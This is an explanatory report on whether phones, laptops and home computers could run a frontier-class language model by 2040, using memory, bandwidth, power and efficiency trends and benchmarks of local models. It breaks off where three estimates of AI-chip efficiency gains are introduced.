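# Hardware efficiency and whether a frontier-class AI model could run on consumer devices by 2040

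## What does it take to run a frontier model, and what can a consumer device supply?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. The most capable models run in data centres on racks of accelerators (chips for neural-network arithmetic, such as GPUs), and people use them over the internet. Phones and laptops can run much smaller models.

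Hardware efficiency is one reason to think the gap could close. It is usually measured as performance per watt, the operations a chip does each second for each watt of power, and it has improved steadily for about eighty years. Memory has also grown, and developers keep getting more out of small models. If all this continues, by 2040 a phone, laptop, gaming PC or small desktop for local AI might run a frontier-class model, meaning one as able as the best publicly available models of December 2026.

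Whether a consumer device could run a frontier model by 2040 depends on which model is meant. It could be a frontier model from 2026, with its original weights unchanged apart from rounding. It could be a later model with the same ability. Or it could be a model that matches the best that data centres offer in 2040.

A given model can be made smaller only by rounding its parameters, so running the same model on a phone depends on better phones. Matching its ability on a phone is easier, because models can improve as well as devices. Two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 show how loosely ability follows size. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, using the same base model as June's GLM-5.2 and no added parameters. Its score on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, was 66.9, up from 46.2 for GLM-5.2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which collects these figures, also reports that an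 independent index placed GLM-5.3 level with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has nearly four times as many parameters.

A device that can run a given frontier model can also match its ability, but a device could match that ability by running a different model. The frontier will keep advancing through 2040. Data centres will buy the better chips too, and they can link thousands of them together, so a laptop could comfortably run a 2026-class model and still be far behind the 2040 frontier.

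### How a language model writes one token

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. They generate an answer one token at a time, and the hardware repeats the same cycle for each token. GLM-5.2 is a good example because it is an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) and SemiAnalysis lists its internal dimensions.

The cycle starts when the software looks up a list of 6,144 numbers that represents the latest token. The list then passes through 78 layers. In each layer's attention part, the chip compares the current token with earlier ones and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In the feed-forward part, it multiplies the list by large grids of weights. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list into a score for each of 154,880 possible next tokens. The software picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the text and repeats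 the cycle.

GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts. In 75 of its 78 layers, the feed-forward weights are divided into 256 separate blocks, called experts, plus one block that every token uses. A small router picks 8 of the 256 experts for each token. The next token may need any of the other 248, so the device has to keep them all readily available. The weights used for a given token are called the active parameters, and they make up about 40 billion of the model's 753 billion parameters.

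Each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the standard estimate of about two FLOP (floating-point operations) per active weight for each token. The chip also has to fetch all of these weights from main memory for every token, because they take up tens of gigabytes and even a large graphics card has only about a hundred megabytes of memory on the chip itself. It can't start on the next token early, because that token depends on the current one.

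To avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every new token, which would be very wasteful, the software stores some of the intermediate results that attention needs. It keeps these results for each earlier token, from every layer, in the key-value cache. The cache grows with each token that the model reads or writes, and its size depends heavily on the model's design. With GLM-5.2's dimensions, uncompressed keys and values would take about 5 MB per token at 16 bits per number, or 500 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. GLM-5.2 instead stores a compressed version of 576 numbers per layer for each token, which reduces the cache for the same context to about 9 GB. Its full million-token context would still need about 94 GB.

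The chip also needs to read only part of that cache for each token. An indexer in the model selects 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to, and fetching their entries means reading about 0.2 GB, plus the indexer's own scan of the text. Other developers have also tried to reduce this memory traffic. DeepSeek (2026) describes a cache for its V4 models that also compresses along the length of the text, and in Kimi K3 only 24 of the 93 layers use the kind of attention whose cache keeps growing. So for a single user of a recent model, the weights account for most of the memory traffic unless the context is extremely long.

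Reading a prompt depends less on memory speed and more on arithmetic speed than writing an answer does, although both use the same weights. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them through a layer together, using each weight it fetches for the whole group. Reading a 10,000-token prompt with GLM-5.2 takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. A device that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would take 8 seconds to start answering, while one that sustained 2 trillion would take nearly seven minutes.

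Very long prompts need more computation than this, because in the plain form of attention the chip compares each token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a September 2026 report, Jason Li timed how long four commercial models took to produce their first token. The wait grew quadratically with context length for the two GPT-5.6 models and almost linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The report appears on the *Leading AI companies* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

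Speculative decoding partly avoids the need for one full read per token. A small add-on guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.2 averaged 5.47 tokens per pass in Z.ai's best configuration. A mixture-of-experts model saves less than this figure suggests, because each guessed token is routed to its own set of experts. If those choices were independent, checking six tokens together would use about 44 of the 256 experts in a layer instead of 8, and the bytes read per accepted token would fall by about a third at best. One full read per token is still a fair first estimate for a device with a single user.

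### Storage, bandwidth, arithmetic and power

The cycle puts four demands on a device. It has to hold all the weights, fetch the active ones fast enough, do the arithmetic, and supply the power for both the fetching and the arithmetic. Simple formulas cover the first three:

- storage in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8
- bytes read per token = active parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8
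- FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The memory bandwidth a device needs is the bytes per token times the tokens per second, and the arithmetic speed it needs is the FLOP per token times the tokens per second. The key-value cache takes some additional storage and bandwidth. Power is the energy per token times the tokens per second, and the device has to dissipate all of it as heat.

A mixture of experts reduces the bandwidth and arithmetic a model needs, but not the storage. By the formulas, GLM-5.2 would need about nineteen times as much bandwidth and arithmetic if it used all its parameters for every token.

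Precision, the number of bits per parameter, is the only term a user can change after the model is trained. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 at 16 bits, which takes about 1,500 GB, and at 8 bits, which takes half that. Quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer bits, can halve the memory again by reducing the precision to 4 bits, which is now common practice. DeepSeek ships its V4 models with the expert weights, which are nearly all of the weights, at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8. Moonshot AI applied the rounding during the later stages of Kimi K3's training so that the model could adapt to it.

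Models described as 4-bit take up slightly more than 4 bits per weight. MXFP4, the format Moonshot AI uses, stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, and developers often keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A model size calculated at exactly 4 bits per weight is therefore a minimum, probably 5 to 10 per cent below the space a user would need.

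"Storage" here also has to mean working memory, which the chip can read at full speed. Many phones have 512 GB of flash storage, enough to hold 377 GB of weights, but fast phone flash delivers only about 4 GB a second, and a fast solid-state drive in a PC about 14. At 20 GB per token, the phone would take about five seconds to read the weights for each token, and the PC about one and a half.

### How large frontier models are

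Most laboratories do not disclose the size of their best models, but Elon Musk has given figures for the Grok models made by his company xAI. He told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. He later put the base model of Grok 4.5 at 1.5 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, and Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). If all these numbers are right, xAI's models went from 3 trillion parameters down to 1.5 trillion and back up to 2.5 trillion, so newer models are not always larger.

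For other closed models there are only outside estimates of size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* worked backwards from price and speed to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, had about 400 billion parameters, well below the likely size of the original GPT-4. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) infers size from how many obscure facts a model can recall. It estimates about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90 per cent range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

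Those ranges are wide, and the central estimates are uncertain too. Different ways of scoring the same test have put GPT-5.5 anywhere from about 1.5 to about 10 trillion parameters. For GLM-5.2, whose true size is public, Li's estimate is about 1.0 trillion, a third too high. People outside the laboratories can say little more than that these models have roughly 1 to 10 trillion parameters. The estimates are also for models from earlier in 2026, and their successors might be larger or smaller.

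Parameter counts are known for open-weight models. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot AI released its weights on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Yicai Global). DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. NVIDIA (2026) lists the August release, which has an attached module for speculative decoding, at 1.65 trillion. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, also with 49 billion active, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral had published the weights by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

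*GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) lists 744 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active, but SemiAnalysis counts 753.3 billion in the downloadable file, and NVIDIA also gives 753 billion. The extra parameters are very likely the add-on that predicts tokens ahead, because the listed dimensions give about 744 billion for the 78 main layers plus the input and output tables, and one more expert layer would add about 10 billion. The difference takes up about 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, too little to change any conclusion.

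| Model | Parameters | Active parameters | Storage at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 6.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB | 20 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 500 GB | 24.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 24.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 52 GB |
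| Hypothetical large model | 5 trillion | 150 to 250 billion (assumed) | 2,500 GB | 75 to 125 GB |

The hypothetical model in the last row represents the larger closed models. Its five trillion parameters are close to Li's central figure for GPT-5.5 and somewhat under Musk's figure for Grok 5. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of such a model's parameters would be active, so the assumed range uses the 3 to 5 per cent found in the table's open models.

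### The reference example: GLM-5.2 at 4 bits

GLM-5.2 is the most useful reference for estimating hardware requirements, because its size is public and its requirements are near the low end of what a frontier model might need. Stored at 4 bits each, its 753 billion parameters take up 377 GB. For each token, the chip must read 20 GB from memory and do 8 × 10^10 floating-point operations. Generating ten tokens a second therefore requires 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 0.8 trillion operations a second.

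This section uses GLM-5.2 only as a reference for size, since it is not frontier-class. In Moonshot AI's July 2026 comparison, it scores 46.2 on DeepSWE, against 70 for Claude Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap with the same base model, so a 753-billion-parameter model can evidently be considerably more capable than GLM-5.2 was in June. It is uncertain whether a model of that size can match all the abilities of the best closed models of December, so this section also considers a 5-trillion-parameter model. That model needs 2.5 TB of memory and, at the assumed share of active parameters, 750 to 1,250 GB/s of memory bandwidth to generate the same ten tokens a second.

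Ten tokens a second is a modest target. It is about seven words a second, which is faster than most people read and fast enough for chat. But current models also write long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and when they work as agents, nobody is reading along. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 at its high setting uses about 50,000 output tokens per task, which would take about 83 minutes at ten tokens a second. GLM-5.2 at its maximum setting used 96,000, which would take two hours and forty minutes.

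### What current devices supply

The table compares GLM-5.2's requirements with four kinds of device on sale in 2025 and 2026. The devices' memory and bandwidth figures come from the manufacturers' specifications. The last column divides bandwidth by 20 GB, which gives the speed each device could reach if its memory could hold the model. Real speeds are lower because no chip uses its full bandwidth all the time.

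| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Sustained power | How many times too small for 377 GB | Tokens per second, if the model fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 to 16 GB | 77 to 85 GB/s | about 3 to 5 W | 24 to 31 | about 4 |
| Laptop with 128 GB (MacBook Pro, M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | below 140 W, the charger's rating | 3 | about 30 |
| Gaming PC (one GeForce RTX 5090) | 32 GB on the card | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W for the card | 12 | about 90 |
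| Small AI desktop (NVIDIA DGX Spark) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 140 W for the chip | 3 | about 14 |

The power figures are less comparable than the other figures. Phone makers do not publish sustained power, and 3 to 5 W is roughly the heat a sealed, fanless case can shed before it becomes uncomfortable to hold. Apple does not publish sustained power for its laptop chips either, so the charger's rating gives only an upper limit.

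The clearest shortfall is in memory capacity. None of the four devices can hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, though three have enough bandwidth to run it at ten or more tokens a second. The graphics card has by far the fastest memory but only a quarter as much as the laptop. A gaming PC also has system memory, often 64 GB and at most about 256 GB on a consumer motherboard, but the processor reads it at around 90 GB/s, little faster than a phone reads its own. The 5-trillion-parameter model needs about 20 times as much memory as the laptop or the small desktop has, and more than 150 times as much as the phone has.

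In 2025 Apple was already selling a Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB of memory and 819 GB/s of bandwidth for a little under $10,000. That is enough for the reference example, GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with room for a long context. The memory is far too small for Kimi K3, let alone a model that needs 2.5 TB, and the price is high for a consumer device.

Phones also lack bandwidth. Even with 377 GB of memory, a current phone would generate about four tokens a second, and it would need roughly two and a half times its present bandwidth to reach ten. The operating system and other apps also take up several gigabytes of the phone's memory, so the capacity shortfall is larger than the table shows.

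Arithmetic is the smallest difficulty when a device writes an answer for one person. This takes 0.8 trillion operations a second, and a good phone's graphics processor can do a few trillion. NVIDIA advertises the DGX Spark at 1,000 trillion, though that figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. Reading a long prompt is harder. A phone that managed 2 trillion operations a second would take about seven minutes to read 10,000 tokens, and agents that work through large collections of files read far more than that.

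The phone has far less power available than anything else in the table. A phone that uses 4 W to generate ten tokens a second has 0.4 joules for each token, with which it must move 20 GB and do 80 billion operations. A laptop running at 60 W would have 6 joules for the same work. Extra memory chips would not help the phone, because heat is the limit. To run this model at this speed, it needs hardware that uses less energy per byte and per operation.

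## What can consumer hardware run today, and how far behind the frontier is it?

GLM-5.2 is too large for most home computers, so people who run AI at home use smaller models. Some are dense models of about 30 billion parameters, which use every parameter for every token and fit on one gaming graphics card. Others are mixture-of-experts models with 100 billion parameters or more, which need a computer with a lot of memory.

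### Local models and machines in late 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 for use on people's own computers. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a dense model with 30 billion parameters, 28 billion for text and 2 billion for images. Meta trained it on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation. The model would normally need over 55 GB of memory but takes up less than 20 GB at 4 bits, according to Meta's figures quoted in *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026). That leaves more than 12 GB on a 32 GB graphics card for the key-value cache and other software.

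Artificial Analysis independently runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Its *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists a score of 35 for Meta's model and 38 for Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. Alibaba's next version, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52, within one point of GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

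At 4 bits, Qwen3.8 27B takes up 13.5 GB. With the bandwidths given earlier, that limits it to about 130 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, 45 on an M5 Max laptop and 20 on a DGX Spark without speculative decoding.

The DGX Spark makes more sense for mixture-of-experts (sparse) models. Like AMD's Ryzen AI Halo and the RTX Spark laptops, it has 128 GB of memory that the main processor and the graphics processor share. That is enough for a model of roughly 230 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with a little space left for the cache and the operating system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs about 60 GB. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 142 GB, is slightly too large and would have to be rounded to fewer than 3.6 bits per parameter to fit.

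Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* counts V4 Flash among the models for a 128 GB MacBook Pro. It tracks the best open model the laptop could run from May 2024 to May 2026, and the index score rose 4.7-fold from 10 over that period. Since the laptop stayed the same, the whole gain came from better models. Hugging Face calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but that reads too much into the index, because a model that scores 40 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

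In November the developer Edge0 (2026) released Edge0-145B, a sparse model with 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active. Edge0 reports that in its own tests on a laptop, the model used at most 29 GB of memory, generated more than 80 tokens a second and typically drew about 120 W.

The 29 GB must be only part of the model. Edge0 also describes an expert library of about 40 GB in system memory and about 48 GB of "vocabulary data" on the solid-state drive. These two total 88 GB, or just under 5 bits for each of the 145 billion parameters. If more than half of the model is a lookup table, its parameter count means less than it would for an ordinary model. The speed is at least plausible. Ten billion active parameters at that precision take up about 6 GB, so 80 tokens a second would need around 490 GB/s, which an M5 Max can supply.

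### What phones run

Phones run much smaller models. Oberoi puts the latest versions of Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones, at roughly 4 billion parameters, and Edge0 puts Apple's on-device model at about 3 billion. In April 2026, Google also released E2B and E4B, two small versions of its open model Gemma 4. dsebastien writes in *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* that both fit comfortably on a modern phone.

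The investor Tunguz (2026) judged that Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, and so estimated that phones lag the frontier by 23 months. He estimated a lag of three to four months for laptops. The phone figure is only a rough guide because it rests on one pair of models, but a lag of about two years is believable for a device with a tenth of a laptop's memory.

Edge0 reports getting much further, with a 35-billion-parameter model that writes more than 37 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max in about 2.5 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 17.5 GB, so most of it must stay in flash storage. At 37 tokens a second, flash that delivers 4 GB a second could supply only about 0.1 GB of weights per token, so nearly all the other weights needed for each token would already have to be in memory.

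### Epoch AI's estimate of the lag

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. To estimate how large a model each card could hold, it assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit models, plus 6.6 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. This gave about 27 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and about 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch AI then searched public leaderboards for the strongest open models within a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 period and 40 billion for the RTX 5090 period.

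Epoch AI compared the models on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects; the Artificial Analysis index; and the rating on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. For each measure, it fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the frontier, and took the average distance between them.

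| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena rating | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

The three shorter lags partly measure the same thing, because the index at that time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The small models were a year behind in users' votes, but they were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

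Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Assuming a short cache also makes the small models look better. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would need about 15 GB of cache and leave room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. But Epoch AI also left out models that are split between the card and the computer's system memory. It expected that including them would shorten the lag modestly, though they would run more slowly.

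### Has the lag changed since?

Epoch AI's later estimates cover open models of any size. In June 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a finding by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The lag can be longer in particular fields. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) cites an October estimate from Epoch AI of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Most leading open models are far too large for a home computer, so consumer devices should lag further behind than these figures.

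The Artificial Analysis scores give a rough update on the lag for models that fit on one graphics card. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) placed Qwen3.5 27B level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The lag behind GPT-5's best setting was longer.

Qwen3.8 27B came closer. It scored 52 in August, about the same as the 51 that Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reported for GPT-5.4 in July. A tracker by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, places GPT-5.4 at 3.4 months before GLM-5.2, or around March 2026, which makes the lag about five months. This is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk, because it is a single result for an unusually good small model, while Epoch AI averaged over a trend.

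Qwen3.8 27B did not match the August frontier either. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 in July, and OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so the frontier is now even further ahead.

### Intelligence per watt

The benchmark lag between local and frontier models accounts for a device only as a limit on model size. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) also measured how much power local models use and how many everyday questions they can handle. They tested more than 20 models from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families, counting a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters, whatever its total size. The hardware ranged from an Apple desktop with the M4 Max chip to data-centre accelerators such as NVIDIA's B200.

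The questions numbered just over a million. Half a million were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection, half a million were reasoning problems from NaturalReasoning, and 38,500 came from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. On the reasoning and exam questions, a model had to give the right answer. On the chat prompts, it succeeded if another language model judged its reply at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

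The study's best-known result is that local models could handle 88.7 per cent of these questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of the 20 or more models got it right. This is generous, particularly for multiple choice. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so at least one of twenty models guessing at random would be right 88 per cent of the time. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, handled 71.3 per cent.

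That average also covers a wide range of scores. The model succeeded on 88.9 per cent of the chat prompts but only 64.9 per cent of the reasoning problems, where GPT-5 scored 82.9 per cent. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, the model scored 51.5 per cent.

Intelligence per watt is the share of questions answered correctly, divided by the average power in watts. The study follows it through the best pairing of local model and chip in each year:

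| Year | Model | Chip | Questions answered | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

The measure improved 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to the models and 1.7 to the chips. The first factor is 71.3 divided by 23.2. The second is the fall in average power, from about 293 W to 171 W by the table's figures.

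The model gain can't continue at this rate on the same questions, because a perfect score would be only 1.4 times the 2025 result. Some of the gain depended on extra memory, since Mixtral fits on a 24 GB card and gpt-oss-120B does not.

Accuracy per watt also does not account for time, unlike the usual measure of performance per watt. A chip that uses half the power scores twice as well even if it takes ten times as long. In the study's phone test, an iPhone 16 Pro running the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B at 4 bits achieved seven times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt. But it took 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for the M4 Max, and its accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 44.5. Its accuracy per joule, which does account for time, was only about twice as high. The iPhone also drew 9.5 W, roughly twice what a phone can sustain.

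Local AI's performance per joule improved 18-fold over 16 months, with better chips accounting for a factor of 5.9. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the chip gain to dedicated arithmetic units and faster memory such as HBM3e. Because HBM3e is found in data-centre accelerators, the chip gain is not a good guide to how fast phones and laptops improve.

The comparison with data-centre chips has a similar measurement problem. When each chip answered one question at a time, the B200 achieved 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. The published accuracy and efficiency figures imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 W when running the Qwen3 models, more than the B200 did, but Apple sells laptops with that chip and a 140 W charger. If the true power was closer to 140 W, the M4 Max would have the higher accuracy per watt.

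The data centre's main advantage is batching, which means serving many requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. With 64 requests at once, the B200 answered 11 to 20 times as many questions correctly per joule as it did with one. On Qwen3-8B, that was about 28 times as many per joule as the M4 Max, or more than ten times as many if the Apple chip actually drew 140 W. A personal device usually has only one user, so it can't batch requests this way.

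### Small models on long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from chat prompts and exam questions, which a model answers in one reply. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps, so a difference in accuracy that hardly shows on an exam can determine whether an agent is useful. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from errors completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time.

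Small models do well on short agent tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5 over 16,542 runs. The strongest open model matched GPT-5 overall. GPT-5 was better at long-horizon planning, where a model must keep track of constraints over many steps, though neither was reliable at it. GPT-5 was nine months old by then, so the gap between open models and the frontier was larger than this comparison shows.

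*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that this is good enough for most of what people want from a personal agent, such as scheduling, summarising and calling other software. It concedes a substantial gap in open-ended science, loosely specified programming and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

Results for whole tasks show a larger gap:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6 27B | A leading model of summer 2026 |
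|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 76.0% | 77.2% | 97% (Claude Opus 5) |
| τ³-Banking (handling bank customers' requests) | 23.5% | 16.7% | 51.3% (Qwen3.8-Max) |

The small models' scores are published results collected by Hugging Face. The Claude score comes from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), whose benchmark is evidently SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen3.8-Max score comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which calls it the best of any model tested. The test set-ups may differ, so small differences mean little, but the differences here are large. Muse Glimmer fails 24 per cent of the software tasks, while Claude Opus 5 fails 3 per cent. On the banking test, the best model succeeds more than twice as often. Muse Glimmer looks much stronger on GPQA Diamond, where it scores 83.5 per cent, close to the 85 per cent that GPT-5 scored in 2025.

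Models run at home are less capable mainly because they have to be smaller. Running the same model on consumer hardware reduces its ability only slightly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the open model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 terminal tasks, using a compressed version on an Apple M4 Max and comparing it with the model on eight data-centre GPUs. It completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks on the Apple chip and 39.7 per cent on the GPUs, but the Apple chip took about eleven times as long.

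A smaller model also stores fewer facts. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5, although the three had similar scores on the overall index. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. An agent with web search can look up some missing facts, but it has to identify when a search is needed.

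The newest version of the Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to long tasks, with tests of software engineering, business operations and scientific work in a terminal. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on it and Meta's Muse Glimmer scores 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* and *Muse Glimmer*. These scores can't be compared with the earlier 52 and 35, because the new tests are harder for every model. But the relative gap between the two models has widened, which suggests that long tasks separate small models that looked fairly similar before.

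Qwen3.8 27B also writes about 110,000 tokens per task to reach its score, based on 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second. At the maximum speeds calculated earlier, writing that much would take about 14 minutes on an RTX 5090, 40 minutes on an M5 Max laptop and an hour and a half on a DGX Spark. Reading the input would add to these times, because the model read 77 tokens for every one it wrote across the whole index. Much of that input is earlier text sent again at each step, and a home computer can avoid reprocessing it only if it has enough memory to cache it.

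## How fast has performance per watt improved?

The amount of computing a phone or laptop can do within its heat limit depends on its performance per watt, which engineers have measured since the first electronic computers.

### The record since the 1940s

The standard long-term record of performance per watt comes from Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) divides the number of computations a machine performs in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. The performance figures came from the economist William Nordhaus, who had put computers from different eras on one scale, and Koomey used benchmarks to add newer machines.

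The power figures are measurements, not manufacturers' ratings. For the early machines, Koomey used surveys that Martin Weik compiled for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories between 1955 and 1964. His team measured the power that many later computers drew at full load, excluding the screens of portable models. These computers came from Microsoft's archive, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and private owners.

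Computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend known as Koomey's law. That is 40 doublings, or roughly a trillionfold gain. A steady exponential fits the data well (R² of 0.983), though the pace varied. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years for vacuum-tube computers and every 1.5 years for personal computers, with a big jump when transistors replaced tubes. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same history as energy per operation: about 100 joules in the 1940s, microjoules in early personal computers, nanojoules around the time of the Pentium III, and picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in modern AI chips.

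The pace slowed around 2000. Koomey (2015), in *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, put the doubling time since then at 2.7 years. Writing in Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD put it at about 2.6 years and attributed the slowdown to the physics of shrinking transistors. Efficiency that doubles every two and a half years grows sixteenfold in a decade, compared with a hundredfold if it doubles every year and a half.

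Supercomputers did somewhat better for a while. Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, both for the fastest machine and for the Top500 list as a whole. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the efficiency of the list's most efficient machine rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. That is about 31 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years, with little improvement in the last few lists of the period. These machines all run the same benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic, so none of the gain comes from using fewer bits per number, a change that complicates the record for AI chips.

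### What peak output leaves out

All these figures measure what Koomey and Naffziger call peak-output efficiency, the efficiency of a computer running at full capacity. The two estimate that a typical computer runs at its peak only 1 to 2 per cent of the time, so the energy it uses while idle can matter more.

Suppose a laptop draws 40 W for 1 per cent of the day and idles at 2 W for the rest. Idling then accounts for 83 per cent of its energy use. Halving the idle power would cut the laptop's total energy use by 42 per cent without making it compute more efficiently.

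Koomey and Naffziger therefore also tracked typical-use efficiency, which divides a computer's maximum speed by its average power over a year of normal use. For AMD's notebook chips, this doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Typical-use efficiency also grew faster than peak-output efficiency in servers, doubling every 1.7 years rather than every 2.9 between 2009 and 2016. AMD later reported a 31.7-fold gain for its mobile processors between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years.

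Reductions in idle power help a local language model very little, because a laptop's graphics processor and memory are busy the whole time it writes an answer, and an agent can keep them busy for hours. The slower peak-output trend is therefore the relevant one. Koomey and Naffziger also expected the faster trend to fade, because once idle power is close to zero, the only energy left to save is the energy used for computing.

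### Three estimates for AI chips

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast the performance per watt of AI chips has improved, and contributed to a third. The three estimates range from 26 to 40 per cent a year.

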